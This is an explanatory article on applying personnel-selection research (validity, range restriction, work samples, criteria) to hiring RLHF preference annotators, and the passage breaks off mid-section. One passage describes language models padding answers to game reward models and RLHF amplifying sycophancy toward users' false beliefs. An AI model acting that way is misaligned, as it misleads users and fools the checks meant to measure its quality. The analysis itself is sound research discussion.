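# Personnel selection research applied to hiring preference annotators

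## The annotator's job and the basic ideas of personnel selection

Personnel selection is the branch of industrial-organizational psychology that studies how employers choose whom to hire. Its basic method, which has changed little in a century, is to test or interview applicants, hire some of them, and later check how well the scores predicted their work. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face the same problem when they hire annotators, who compare the models' answers and record which one is better. This occupation hardly existed ten years ago. Each recorded choice is called a preference label, and developers use the labels to train later versions of the model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

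*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The documents mostly explain the labeling procedure but give few details on how the companies select and train annotators. Much of the evidence on choosing annotators therefore has to come from other jobs, and it may not hold for this one.

### From prompt to label

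The annotator first writes or receives a prompt, and a model generates two or more answers to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which the annotator chats with a model, chooses between two candidate replies, and can add notes or an overall rating of the conversation. When annotators label every turn, the conversation usually continues from the reply they chose.

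Annotators often mark their choice on a scale. A 5-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an 8-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator must choose. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only A or B for training. The label records only which answer the annotator thought was better, and both may be wrong.

Annotators follow written guidelines rather than just their own taste. The developer and the data vendor first agree on these guidelines, which can be long and full of special cases. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) describes taking 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. For her first task, she read a real user's conversation with a chatbot, compared the replies with a guideline document known as the "bible", gave a grade from 1 to 5 and typed a justification. Five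 people sat in a Zoom room all day to help confused workers.

Academic versions of the task are much simpler. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion, 40 crowd workers read online posts, each with one reply by a person and one by the model GPT-3.5-turbo. They said whether they agreed with each reply and then which was more likely to change the poster's mind. The researchers shuffled the replies and included two simple attention checks, which the survey platform required.

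Commercial projects move fast. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. If a developer takes a month to notice a weak annotator, most of the contract is over, which is one reason to screen people before they start.

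### How labels train a reward model

The developer first uses the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a number, called its reward. Training adjusts the rewards until the gap between two answers predicts how often annotators prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. This procedure does not separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer one a point higher, and the language model can raise its reward by padding its answers. Careless errors fall in both directions, so they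 mostly cancel out over many labels.

Experiments support both points. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced part of a training set with random labels and tested the resulting reward models on a standard benchmark. Accuracy fell only from 84.3% with no random labels to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and 75.7% when half were. The evidence on consistent errors comes from studying sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took prompts in which the user holds a false belief and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement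 rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the others.

The experiment does not trace the tilt to particular annotators, but the paper's mathematics shows how labels that favor agreement would produce it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two other possible sources of bias: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could bias many annotators in the same direction at once, though this is still a hypothesis. Hiring more annotators of the same kind does not reduce an error they share. Screening only for carelessness does not remove it either, and a badly designed screen could select for people who make it.

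### Who does the work in 2026

Crowd workers on survey sites still do small labeling jobs, but much of the paid work now goes through data firms that supply contractors to AI developers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as suppliers of coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

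The journalist Josh Dzieza followed one of Mercor's contractors in a feature that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 ran as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya, a pseudonym, was an out-of-work content marketer who had once been a freelance reporter. An AI interviewer named Melvin screened her by video, asking specific questions about her résumé. Weeks later she got a job offer, which came with a background check and monitoring software for her computer. On her first project, she joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. The client cancelled it within days. The onboarding call for her next project began 45 minutes after she signed. She was to judge conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam, for tone and for how well the chatbot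 followed instructions.

Other data workers earn far less than bianet's specialists. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey is only a rough guide to annotators, because a union helped run it and it includes people who check search results as well as those who label chatbot answers. Still, it is hard to see how one hiring rule could suit both a $15 job with little training and a $150 job reviewing legal advice.

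### Predictors, criteria and validity

Psychologists would begin with a job analysis, a list of the worker's tasks and the knowledge, skills and other qualities they require. For Katya's second project, the list might include following a conversation in imperfect English, applying a written standard to it, judging tone, and still doing all this properly in the fifth hour of work. A legal project would need a different list.

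A predictor is any test, interview or record that the employer uses to forecast how well an applicant will do these things. Melvin's interview is one. The criterion is the measure of job performance that the predictor is meant to forecast. Older studies used supervisors' ratings, output, sales or grades in training. For annotators, an obvious choice is agreement with other people's labels, but developers differ on whether to use it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement in its 2022 project, unlike OpenAI in its project of the same year.

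Validity is the correlation between predictor and criterion. It is 0 when the scores do not predict performance at all and 1 when they predict it perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, call it the most important practical property of a selection method because a method's economic value is directly proportional to it.

Correlations are hard to picture, so take 100 applicants and a test with a validity of .30. Split them at the median twice, once by test score and once by later performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the groups come out like this:

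| | Better half of performers | Weaker half of performers |
|---|---|---|
| Better half on the test | 30 | 20 |
| Weaker half on the test | 20 | 30 |

An employer who hires the top 50 scorers gets 30 above-median performers, or 60%, compared with 50% from hiring at random. (The exact share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity.) A validity of .50 raises the share to 67%. So even a respectable test misjudges many individuals, and its benefit shows up across many hires.

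Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks people when it is repeated or its items change. It limits validity, because nothing can predict random error. Under the standard assumptions, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose a perfectly reliable test has a true correlation of .50 with annotation quality. If the firm measures quality with a short audit whose reliability is only .36, the researcher will observe a correlation of .50 × √.36 = .30 and may conclude that the test is mediocre. Psychologists therefore often report operational validity, which corrects for error in the criterion (here, the audit).

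Reliability matters for the labels too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The labels evidently depend a good deal on who stays in the pool, although the flips alone don't show which verdict was better. Consistency also doesn't prove quality, since an annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

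### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell proposed sorting predictors into signs and samples. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) recounts that they objected to the habit of using tests as signs, or "indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways". They wanted employers to collect samples of the behavior itself, on the principle that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. They advised employers to search the applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires and, if there were none, to set a work sample test, in which the applicant does a piece of the job under standard conditions.

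For an annotator, a reasoning test or a personality questionnaire is a sign, because the firm has to assume that the trait it measures will show up in the labels. A trial task, a short set of real labeling items that the applicant completes before admission, is a sample. Many screens fall between the two. A law degree is a sign that someone can judge legal answers, while a record of correcting junior colleagues' drafts is closer to a sample. Interviews can be either, depending on whether the questions are about the applicant's character or what the applicant has done.

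The argument for samples is that predicting job performance from them takes less inference. Smith reports other explanations for their success. A realistic task lets people combine several abilities, as they do on the job, and brings out their working habits. It may also simply reward experience. That should worry a firm that hires annotators, because a trial task could then favor people who have labeled for a rival platform over newcomers who would soon overtake them.

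### What has to match

A finding from another occupation carries over to annotation only if the task, the criterion and the applicants are similar enough.

How well a work sample test predicts job performance depends on the kind of task. Smith summarizes a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino of more than 60 work sample studies. Among tests that involved handling objects, such as repairing a gearbox, 43% correlated above .50 with job proficiency, compared with 21% of tests based on language or dealing with people. Annotation belongs with the second group, so the results for manual tests are a poor guide to it. The criterion also matters. When the studies measured success in training instead of job proficiency, the language-based tests did better than the manual ones, 39% to 29%.

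A poor criterion can make even a very realistic test look useless. In 1971 Inskeep studied three tests for sewing machine operators, one of which had them sew a set pattern on a slowed-down production machine. The tests were almost identical to parts of the real job, yet their correlations with piece-rate earnings were −.02, −.06 and −.08. Inskeep didn't explain the result, but Smith suspects the earnings measure was at fault. Annotators' pay would also be a suspect criterion, because it depends partly on how much work is available on the platform. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear.

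Differences between groups of applicants are easier to miss. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) pooled validation studies published between 1964 and 1982 and found lower correlations where the employer had already used the test to decide whom to hire. The likely reason is range restriction. Rejecting low scorers leaves a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation. Similarly, if a data firm admits only practicing lawyers, a reasoning test might show almost no validity among them but still be useful for screening a general pool of crowd workers.

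## How well selection methods predict job performance

Since 2022, psychologists who study hiring have disagreed about how to correct for range restriction. The dispute matters most for tests of general mental ability (GMA), the common factor behind performance on different cognitive tests. A GMA test is one of the best ways to choose workers for almost any job under the older corrections, but a fairly ordinary one under the newer corrections.

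Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which covered 19 selection methods and 85 years of research, was the standard reference for two decades. It drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Pooling was necessary because a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation is .25 and a researcher tests 50 people, chance can easily produce an observed correlation anywhere from 0 to .50. Until the late 1970s, psychologists thought this variation meant that the same test really worked better in some workplaces than in others.

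In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens published a new summary, with lower figures for most methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explained it for practitioners and set the old and new estimates side by side:

| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | 80% credibility interval, 2022 |
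|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Biographical data, empirically keyed | .35 | .38 | .26 to .50 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| GMA tests | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

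Each method is judged by how well it predicts overall job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and is scored on the same scale, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict honesty and rule-following. Biographical data are applicants' answers to questions about their past, and "empirically keyed" means the employer weights each answer by how well it predicted performance in an earlier group of workers.

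The last column shows how much validity varies between settings after allowing for chance. Validity should fall inside the interval in about 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues give the lower ends, and the upper ends follow because the intervals are symmetrical. Schmidt and Hunter's summary gave only averages.

### Why the work sample estimate fell

Work samples are the selection method most similar to the trial tasks that a data firm might set for annotators, so the fall in their estimated validity from .54 to .33 looks discouraging. This fall has little to do with the dispute over range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter took the .54 from a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter, and they noted that the data did not allow a correction for range restriction, so overcorrection cannot have inflated the figure. The same is true of their figure for job knowledge tests.

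The new work sample figure comes from better data. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) re-examined the older reviews and found many problems. Hunter and Hunter had not listed the studies they used. Asher and Sciarrino, whose 1974 review is the source of the previous section's comparison between manual and language-based tests, had wrongly counted some tests as work samples. Some of these were written tests of job knowledge, and others were situational judgment tests, in which applicants say how they would handle a described situation but don't perform the task.

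Some of the studies in that review also compared only the top third and the bottom third of workers. Leaving out the middle exaggerates a correlation, so a true value of .30 would come out at about .36. In other studies, the person who rated an employee's job performance had also given the work sample test or knew the result. Roth and his colleagues found six correlations with this problem, which averaged .69. Asher and Sciarrino's counts of correlations above .50 are therefore probably too high, but these flaws don't obviously explain the gap between manual and language-based tests.

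With the faulty studies removed, the average observed correlation was .26, or .33 after correction for error in measuring job performance. The corrected average was .40 for studies published up to 1982 and .31 for later ones. The results hardly differed between military and civilian jobs, or between supervisors' ratings and objective measures of output, and they showed no clear trend with job complexity. This consistency across jobs is mildly encouraging for applying the figure to a new occupation.

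More seriously, only one of the correlations came from job applicants. The rest came from current employees, who already knew the work and had less reason than applicants to try hard or to cheat. The .33 may also be somewhat low, because Roth and his co-authors lacked the information to correct it for range restriction.

The revision also lowers the validity a firm should expect from combining a work sample with a GMA test. People who do well on one tend to do well on the other. If their validities are r₁ and r₂ and their correlation is r₁₂, the best combination has a validity of √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at .38 and got .63 for the pair, the figure that many textbooks and consultants would have used. With the 2022 validities and the same correlation, the formula gives about .39.

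### How the corrections work

Suppose a researcher gives a test to a company's employees and finds that their scores correlate .25 with their supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and a typical reliability for such ratings is about .60. Dividing .25 by the square root of .60 corrects for this unreliability and gives a correlation of .32.

The correction for range restriction needs one more number, U, which is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. A U of 1.5 means that applicants' scores are spread 50% more widely. The formula is:

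corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = .323 (the .32 before rounding) and U = 1.5, the corrected correlation is .46, nearly double the observed one. The second correction accounts for more than half of the increase. The researcher has to correct for reliability first because the supervisors' ratings also come only from people who were hired.

Both steps require numbers that researchers often have to take from other studies. In their 2022 summary, Sackett and colleagues assumed that job performance ratings had a reliability of about .60 when they estimated the validity of assessment centers, in which trained observers watch candidates perform simulated tasks. Employers mostly use these centers for managers, and later research put the reliability of managers' performance ratings at .46. Using that value raised the estimated validity of assessment centers from .29 to .33, although the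 observed correlation between assessment center scores and performance ratings had not changed.

Objective measures also need the correction for unreliability. A study of supermarket cashiers recorded how many items they scanned per minute in four separate weeks. The reliability was .80 for a single week and .95 for all four weeks together. Dividing by the square root of .80 would raise the observed correlation of .25 to .28 instead of .32. An annotation firm that measures quality over a few days will probably need a larger correction than one that measures it over months.

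The simple range restriction formula also applies only when the employer has selected people on the test alone. This almost never happens, because employers use several sources of information, including managers' unrecorded impressions. Other formulas cover these cases, but they need more information or stronger assumptions.

### Sackett's argument about concurrent studies

Researchers can collect validity data in two main ways. In a typical predictive study, they test applicants and later measure the performance of those the company hires. They have test scores for both applicants and employees, so they can calculate U. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the company. This is quicker, but there are no applicant scores to compare with. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses are concurrent.

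Earlier meta-analysts usually took the average U from the studies that reported one and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because the U values generally came from predictive studies. In a predictive study, the company may reject everyone below a certain test score, which directly narrows the range of scores. In a concurrent study, the company hired people in some other way, perhaps by interview, and researchers gave them the test afterwards. The hiring decisions then narrow the range of test scores only to the extent that the test and the interview favor the same people.

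Hiring can narrow the spread of scores much more on the hiring method itself than on another test. Suppose a company hires the 30% of applicants who do best in an interview. The standard deviation of interview scores among those hired is then about 51% of what it was among all applicants. If a reasoning test correlates .50 with the interview, the standard deviation of its scores falls only to about 90% of its value among all applicants. If the correlation were .90, it would fall to 64%. The general formula for this percentage, as a proportion, is √(1 − r²(1 − u²)), where r is the correlation between the test and the hiring method, and u is the standard deviation of hiring-method scores among those hired divided by that among all applicants, here .51.

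Sackett and colleagues say that the correlation between two different kinds of selection method is almost always below .50, so range restriction in most concurrent studies should be small. Where they saw no sound basis for estimating it, they made no correction, because they consider a slight underestimate better than a large overestimate. They call this the "principle of conservative estimation".

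They do not dispute the formulas, and they report that many colleagues found the point obvious once somebody had made it. One reviewer asked why they hadn't published it 40 years earlier. Practitioners who had failed to reproduce the high textbook values in their own companies were relieved.

### The case for keeping the larger correction

Other psychologists think that Sackett and colleagues dropped a necessary correction because of an assumption. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reanalyzed the 2022 figures and concluded that the correlation between a test and the actual basis for hiring could plausibly reach .90. They also cited several studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer was not extreme. With a correlation of .90 and 30% of applicants hired, the formula above leaves 64% of the original spread, a U of about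 1.6, which would make the traditional correction about right. They also objected that Sackett and colleagues had used a method that corrects too little.

A correlation of .90 is plausible between two similar tests, though not between a test and an interview. Many of the employees in concurrent studies of GMA may have been hired partly on the basis of a GMA test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, notes that psychologists have long called cognitive ability the "workhorse" of employee selection. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, add that employers regularly run validity studies on tests they already use, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

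Ones and Viswesvaran also argue that the way a company hired its employees only partly explains why their scores span a narrow range. The range also narrows when weak workers leave or lose their jobs, very good ones get promoted, or the best applicants turn the company down. Researchers should therefore look at how widely the scores are actually spread, whatever the cause, which Sackett and colleagues had not done.

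For GMA, data on the spread of scores were available. Ones and Viswesvaran calculate that 88% of the studies behind the revised GMA estimate used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests from the US Employment Service. The GATB manual reports the standard deviation of scores in every sample. John Hunter had compared the spread within each job with the spread across all jobs combined, and got a U of about 1.5. Sackett and colleagues rejected this figure as implausible and made no correction for any of the GMA studies, including the predictive ones.

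Applicants for the same job may be more alike than workers in general, which would make Hunter's comparison group too varied, but the difference appears to be small. Ones and Viswesvaran cite a 1994 study by Sackett and Ostgaard in which the standard deviation of applicants' scores was only 10% smaller on average. They would reduce the comparison figure by 10% and then make the correction. They argue that a deliberately low estimate is still biased, which is fair, since making no correction assumes that U is exactly 1.

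They prefer the following estimates from the GATB data. The two right-hand columns are corrected for error in the performance ratings. They differ in whether the formula treats range restriction as direct (selection on the test itself) or indirect (selection on something related to the test).

| Type of job | Observed | Corrected, direct | Corrected, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | .32 | .58 | .74 |
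| Complex setting-up work | .32 | .58 | .73 |
| Technician and skilled | .26 | .49 | .66 |
| Semiskilled | .21 | .40 | .56 |
| Unskilled | .13 | .25 | .39 |

Even if the correction is justified, the estimate for professional jobs ranges from .58 to .74 depending on the formula. In the observed, uncorrected correlations, general mental ability (GMA) still predicts performance more than twice as well in professional jobs as in unskilled ones.

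Schmidt and Hunter's .51 is not directly comparable with the 2022 estimate of .31, because the .51 was for jobs of medium complexity only, while the 2022 estimate included less complex jobs. The table gives an observed .26 for technicians and skilled workers. Correcting it only for ratings with a reliability of .60 gives about .34, so the gap is a little smaller when the jobs are similar.

### How Sackett and colleagues replied

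In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues did more or less what Ones and Viswesvaran had asked for. They repeated Hunter's calculation and took off 10%, using raw data from a newer set of GATB studies with about 38,000 people, roughly as many as in Hunter's set. The estimated spread among applicants was only 6% larger than the average spread among employees, compared with Hunter's estimate of 50%.

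They also went back to Hunter's own set of studies. Other researchers had since extracted the figures again from hundreds of the original technical reports and found less restriction than Hunter did. With the 10% adjustment, their result corresponds to a U of about 1.16. In the earlier example, the test had a validity of .32 after correction for unreliable ratings. A U of 1.06 raises this to .34, a U of 1.16 to .37, and Hunter's 1.5 to .46.

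This is the most persuasive evidence in the exchange because it is a measurement rather than an argument about what is plausible. It supports a small correction rather than none. With the simple formula, the same two values of U would raise the 2022 estimate for GMA from .31 to between .33 and .35. The formulas for indirect restriction would raise it further, but returning to .51 would require a much larger correction.

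Both sides also cited the review by Schmitt and colleagues described in the previous section. For ability tests, that review found an average observed validity of .34 in concurrent studies and .30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test for hiring. Critics took the similarity as evidence that range restriction affects both designs about equally. Sackett and colleagues replied that the critics had left out the most relevant figure, the average of .26 in predictive studies where the employer had used the test. They made a similar point about the GATB studies. Employers in those studies had not used the scores to hire anyone, so the match between predictive and concurrent results shows only that measuring performance now or later makes little difference.

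*Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), a separate reply to Oh, Le and Roth, accepts that some settings produce severe restriction but argues that these are uncommon. This claim is hard to check because most of the original studies don't report how the company had chosen its employees. Methods other than general mental ability (GMA) tests have no equivalent of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) manual, and the size of the correction is still largely a matter of judgment.

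### GMA in studies from this century

Most of the evidence on GMA in this dispute is at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) is a meta-analysis of studies conducted since 2000. It covers 153 samples with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation is .16, and the corrected validity is .22. The researchers did correct the predictive studies for range restriction. An early version, presented at a conference in 2022, covered 113 studies and gave a corrected validity of .23.

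Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen only the conference version, doubted that the sample was representative. By 2000 nearly everyone in the field accepted that GMA predicts performance, so researchers had little reason to publish another study of it. Those who did may have been trying to show that a new test added to GMA or did better. Sackett and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, checked for this. Validities for GMA were similar whether a study found an advantage for a new test, found none, or didn't test for one. Studies that consultants supplied privately also agreed with the published ones.

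The reason the figure is lower than in the older data is less clear. Sackett and colleagues suggest that manufacturing has shrunk and teamwork has grown, so supervisors now rate people partly on cooperation, which GMA predicts less well. Ones and Viswesvaran find this unconvincing because modern jobs also involve more information and more learning. Both could be true, since a job can become more intellectually demanding while supervisors also pay more attention to how people work with others.

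If teamwork is the explanation, .22 may be too low for annotators, who mostly work alone and whose output a firm can check directly. Military research also suggests a higher figure. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reports results from soldiers in four branches of the US armed forces who were observed carrying out practical tasks. After correction for range restriction, their scores correlated .44 with the Armed Forces Qualifying Test and .55 with combinations of cognitive tests. The practical tests were short and most soldiers probably did their best on them, so these figures may overstate how well GMA predicts performance on ordinary working days.

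*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) offers a different explanation, in which education has replaced the test as a screen for ability. Steel and Fariborzi analyzed 649 validity coefficients from the GATB and the Wonderlic, a short commercial GMA test, across four periods. Over time, applicants for a given occupation had become more alike in their test scores, which the researchers attribute to rising education and to employers who require a degree as a stand-in for ability. Range restriction corrections based on recent applicants are now minimal in about 75% of cases. At the extremes, the share of variation in performance that GMA accounts for fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, a drop in the correlation from about .65 to .16.

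On this account, the older and newer estimates can both be right for their own time, because selection for ability now happens at college, before anyone applies for a job. That would make a GMA test less useful to a firm that considers only lawyers, as in the earlier example, than to one that recruits from the general public. Steel and Fariborzi do not take the drop as a reason to give up on testing, because they regard degrees as a very inefficient measure of ability.

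*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) used the revised validities to compare combinations of six methods. It concluded that leaving out the GMA test usually lowers validity little or not at all, and also reduces differences in hiring rates between Black and white applicants. In an earlier calculation by Sackett and colleagues, dropping GMA from a set of six methods lowered the combined validity from .66 to .46 with the old validities, and from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. In September 2025 several of the critics published a joint response, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues), which supports the continued use of such tests for both hiring and university admissions.

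### Choosing a method when the average is uncertain

If an employer hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, as in the previous section's example, 67% of those hired will be above-median performers if the GMA test's validity is .51, 60% if it is .31 and 57% if it is .22. The two lower estimates therefore mean 7 to 10 fewer above-median performers in every hundred hired than the highest one. Even at the lowest estimate, a GMA test beats choosing at random, and it is cheap and ready to use.

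Variation within a single method can matter more than the differences between methods. For structured interviews, a validity at the low end of the interval (.18) gives 56% above-median performers, and one at the high end (.66) gives 73%. An employer that buys an interview package may not get a validity close to the .42 listed in a table.

Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. A label such as "structured interview" covers procedures of very different quality, and some employers take shortcuts in writing the questions or training the interviewers. The studies also define performance differently. Some supervisors rated only how well people did their tasks, while others included helpfulness or rule-breaking, and many reports don't specify which. The job can matter too. Agreeableness, for example, may help in a team but make little difference to someone who works alone.

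They recommend looking at the low end of the interval as well as the average. A cautious employer might prefer empirically keyed biographical data (.38 on average, .26 at the low end) to structured interviews (.42 on average, .18 at the low end). But the scoring key has to come from a large group of workers whose performance the employer has already measured, and a company starting a new kind of work won't have one.

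The order of the methods in the table deserves some caution. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples predict performance better on average than general measures of ability and personality, which fits Wernimont and Campbell's advice to prefer samples to signs. But the gap between work samples (.33) and GMA tests (.31) is far too small to justify choosing one over the other, especially when the corrections behind the two figures are incomplete. Many of the job-specific methods also assume that the applicant already knows the work. Years of experience are a poor substitute for testing that knowledge, since they barely predict performance (.07).

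A large data firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring validity itself. It could test everyone who applies, admit people without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the quality of their labels a month or two later. Range restriction would be small as long as the firm didn't choose people on something closely related to the test. With 1,000 annotators, the margin of error on a correlation of .25 is about .06 either way, compared with .26 in a traditional study of 50 employees. During the study, the firm would have to pay some annotators whom the test would have screened out. It would also need a more dependable measure of quality than the short audit in the earlier example.

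## What counts as good annotation

To find out whether a test picks good annotators, a firm needs a sound measure of how well they do the job. Psychologists call such a measure a criterion, and they call the difficulty of finding a sound one the criterion problem. A measure is deficient if it misses part of the job. For example, a supermarket's count of items scanned per minute misses cashiers' errors in giving change. A measure is contaminated if it records something other than the worker's performance. Annotators' pay is contaminated in this way because it falls when the platform runs out of tasks.

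Most of the studies behind the validity figures in the previous section used supervisors' ratings. These ratings can cover the whole job, but they are not very reliable and may partly reflect how much the supervisor likes someone. Many annotators don't have a supervisor who knows their work. Katya's first project ended too soon for any manager to form a useful opinion of the people on it.

The firm can judge the labels themselves by their agreement with the developer's researchers, their agreement with other annotators, their accuracy on items with a checkable answer, or the performance of a reward model trained on them. An annotator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

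### Agreement with the researchers

Whether annotators should agree with the researchers depends on what the developer hired the annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about matters such as whether an answer is true or what the public finds offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the population. Agreement with the researchers is a natural criterion for the first role. But selecting for agreement defeats the purpose if the developer wants to learn what the public thinks, and it can exclude minority viewpoints.

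OpenAI chose the first role for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the researchers screened applicants for a team of about 40 contractors. Applicants flagged prompts and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, but it wanted a team that could recognize such speech across many areas.

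The researchers set rough cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. The 75% cutoff may have been quite strict, since researchers in an earlier project on text summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The tasks were different, but an applicant who just missed the cutoff may have disagreed with the researchers no more than the researchers disagreed with each other.

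This criterion also misses whatever annotators know that the researchers don't. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. If one of them had flagged an insult that the researchers didn't recognize, the flag would have counted as an error. The question about cultural groups was meant to find this kind of knowledge, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that the question fits poorly with a test of agreement with the researchers.

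Anthropic's 2022 project let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

### What OpenAI's unscreened annotators can tell us

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. This group produced no training data and was used only to check whether the finished model would also please people outside the original team, which it did. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, 77.3% of the time (±1.3) compared with 72.6% (±1.5).

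The comparison does not show that screening made agreement worse, because OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random and the groups did different work. If the unscreened group had easier comparisons, such as a strong model's answer against a weak one's, they would have agreed more often whatever their skill. The screen may also have selected people who noticed more problems and therefore found more to disagree about.

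Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four of them, and tested it on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the annotators shared. But all five groups apparently came from the screened team, so these figures do not compare labels from screened and unscreened people.

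A proper test would have required admitting some applicants regardless of their scores, giving everyone the same comparisons and instructions, and training separate reward models on equal numbers of labels from high and low scorers.

### Agreement with other annotators

Comparing annotators with each other is cheap and requires no answer key, but their agreement measures accuracy only under certain assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 72.6% of the time, as the screened InstructGPT annotators did, p is about .84. But a p of .16 gives the same agreement, because people who are usually wrong also agree with each other. And if their errors are not independent, for example because they all favor longer answers, agreement can be almost perfect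 at any level of accuracy.

Agreement also depends on the instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which presents a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, reports difficulty getting experts to agree, even at $250 an hour. Asking them to concentrate on major errors and omissions was a key improvement.

The most detailed study of screening for agreement used a related task, judging machine-written summaries. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people in the United States through the crowd work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks there, with an approval rate of at least 99%.

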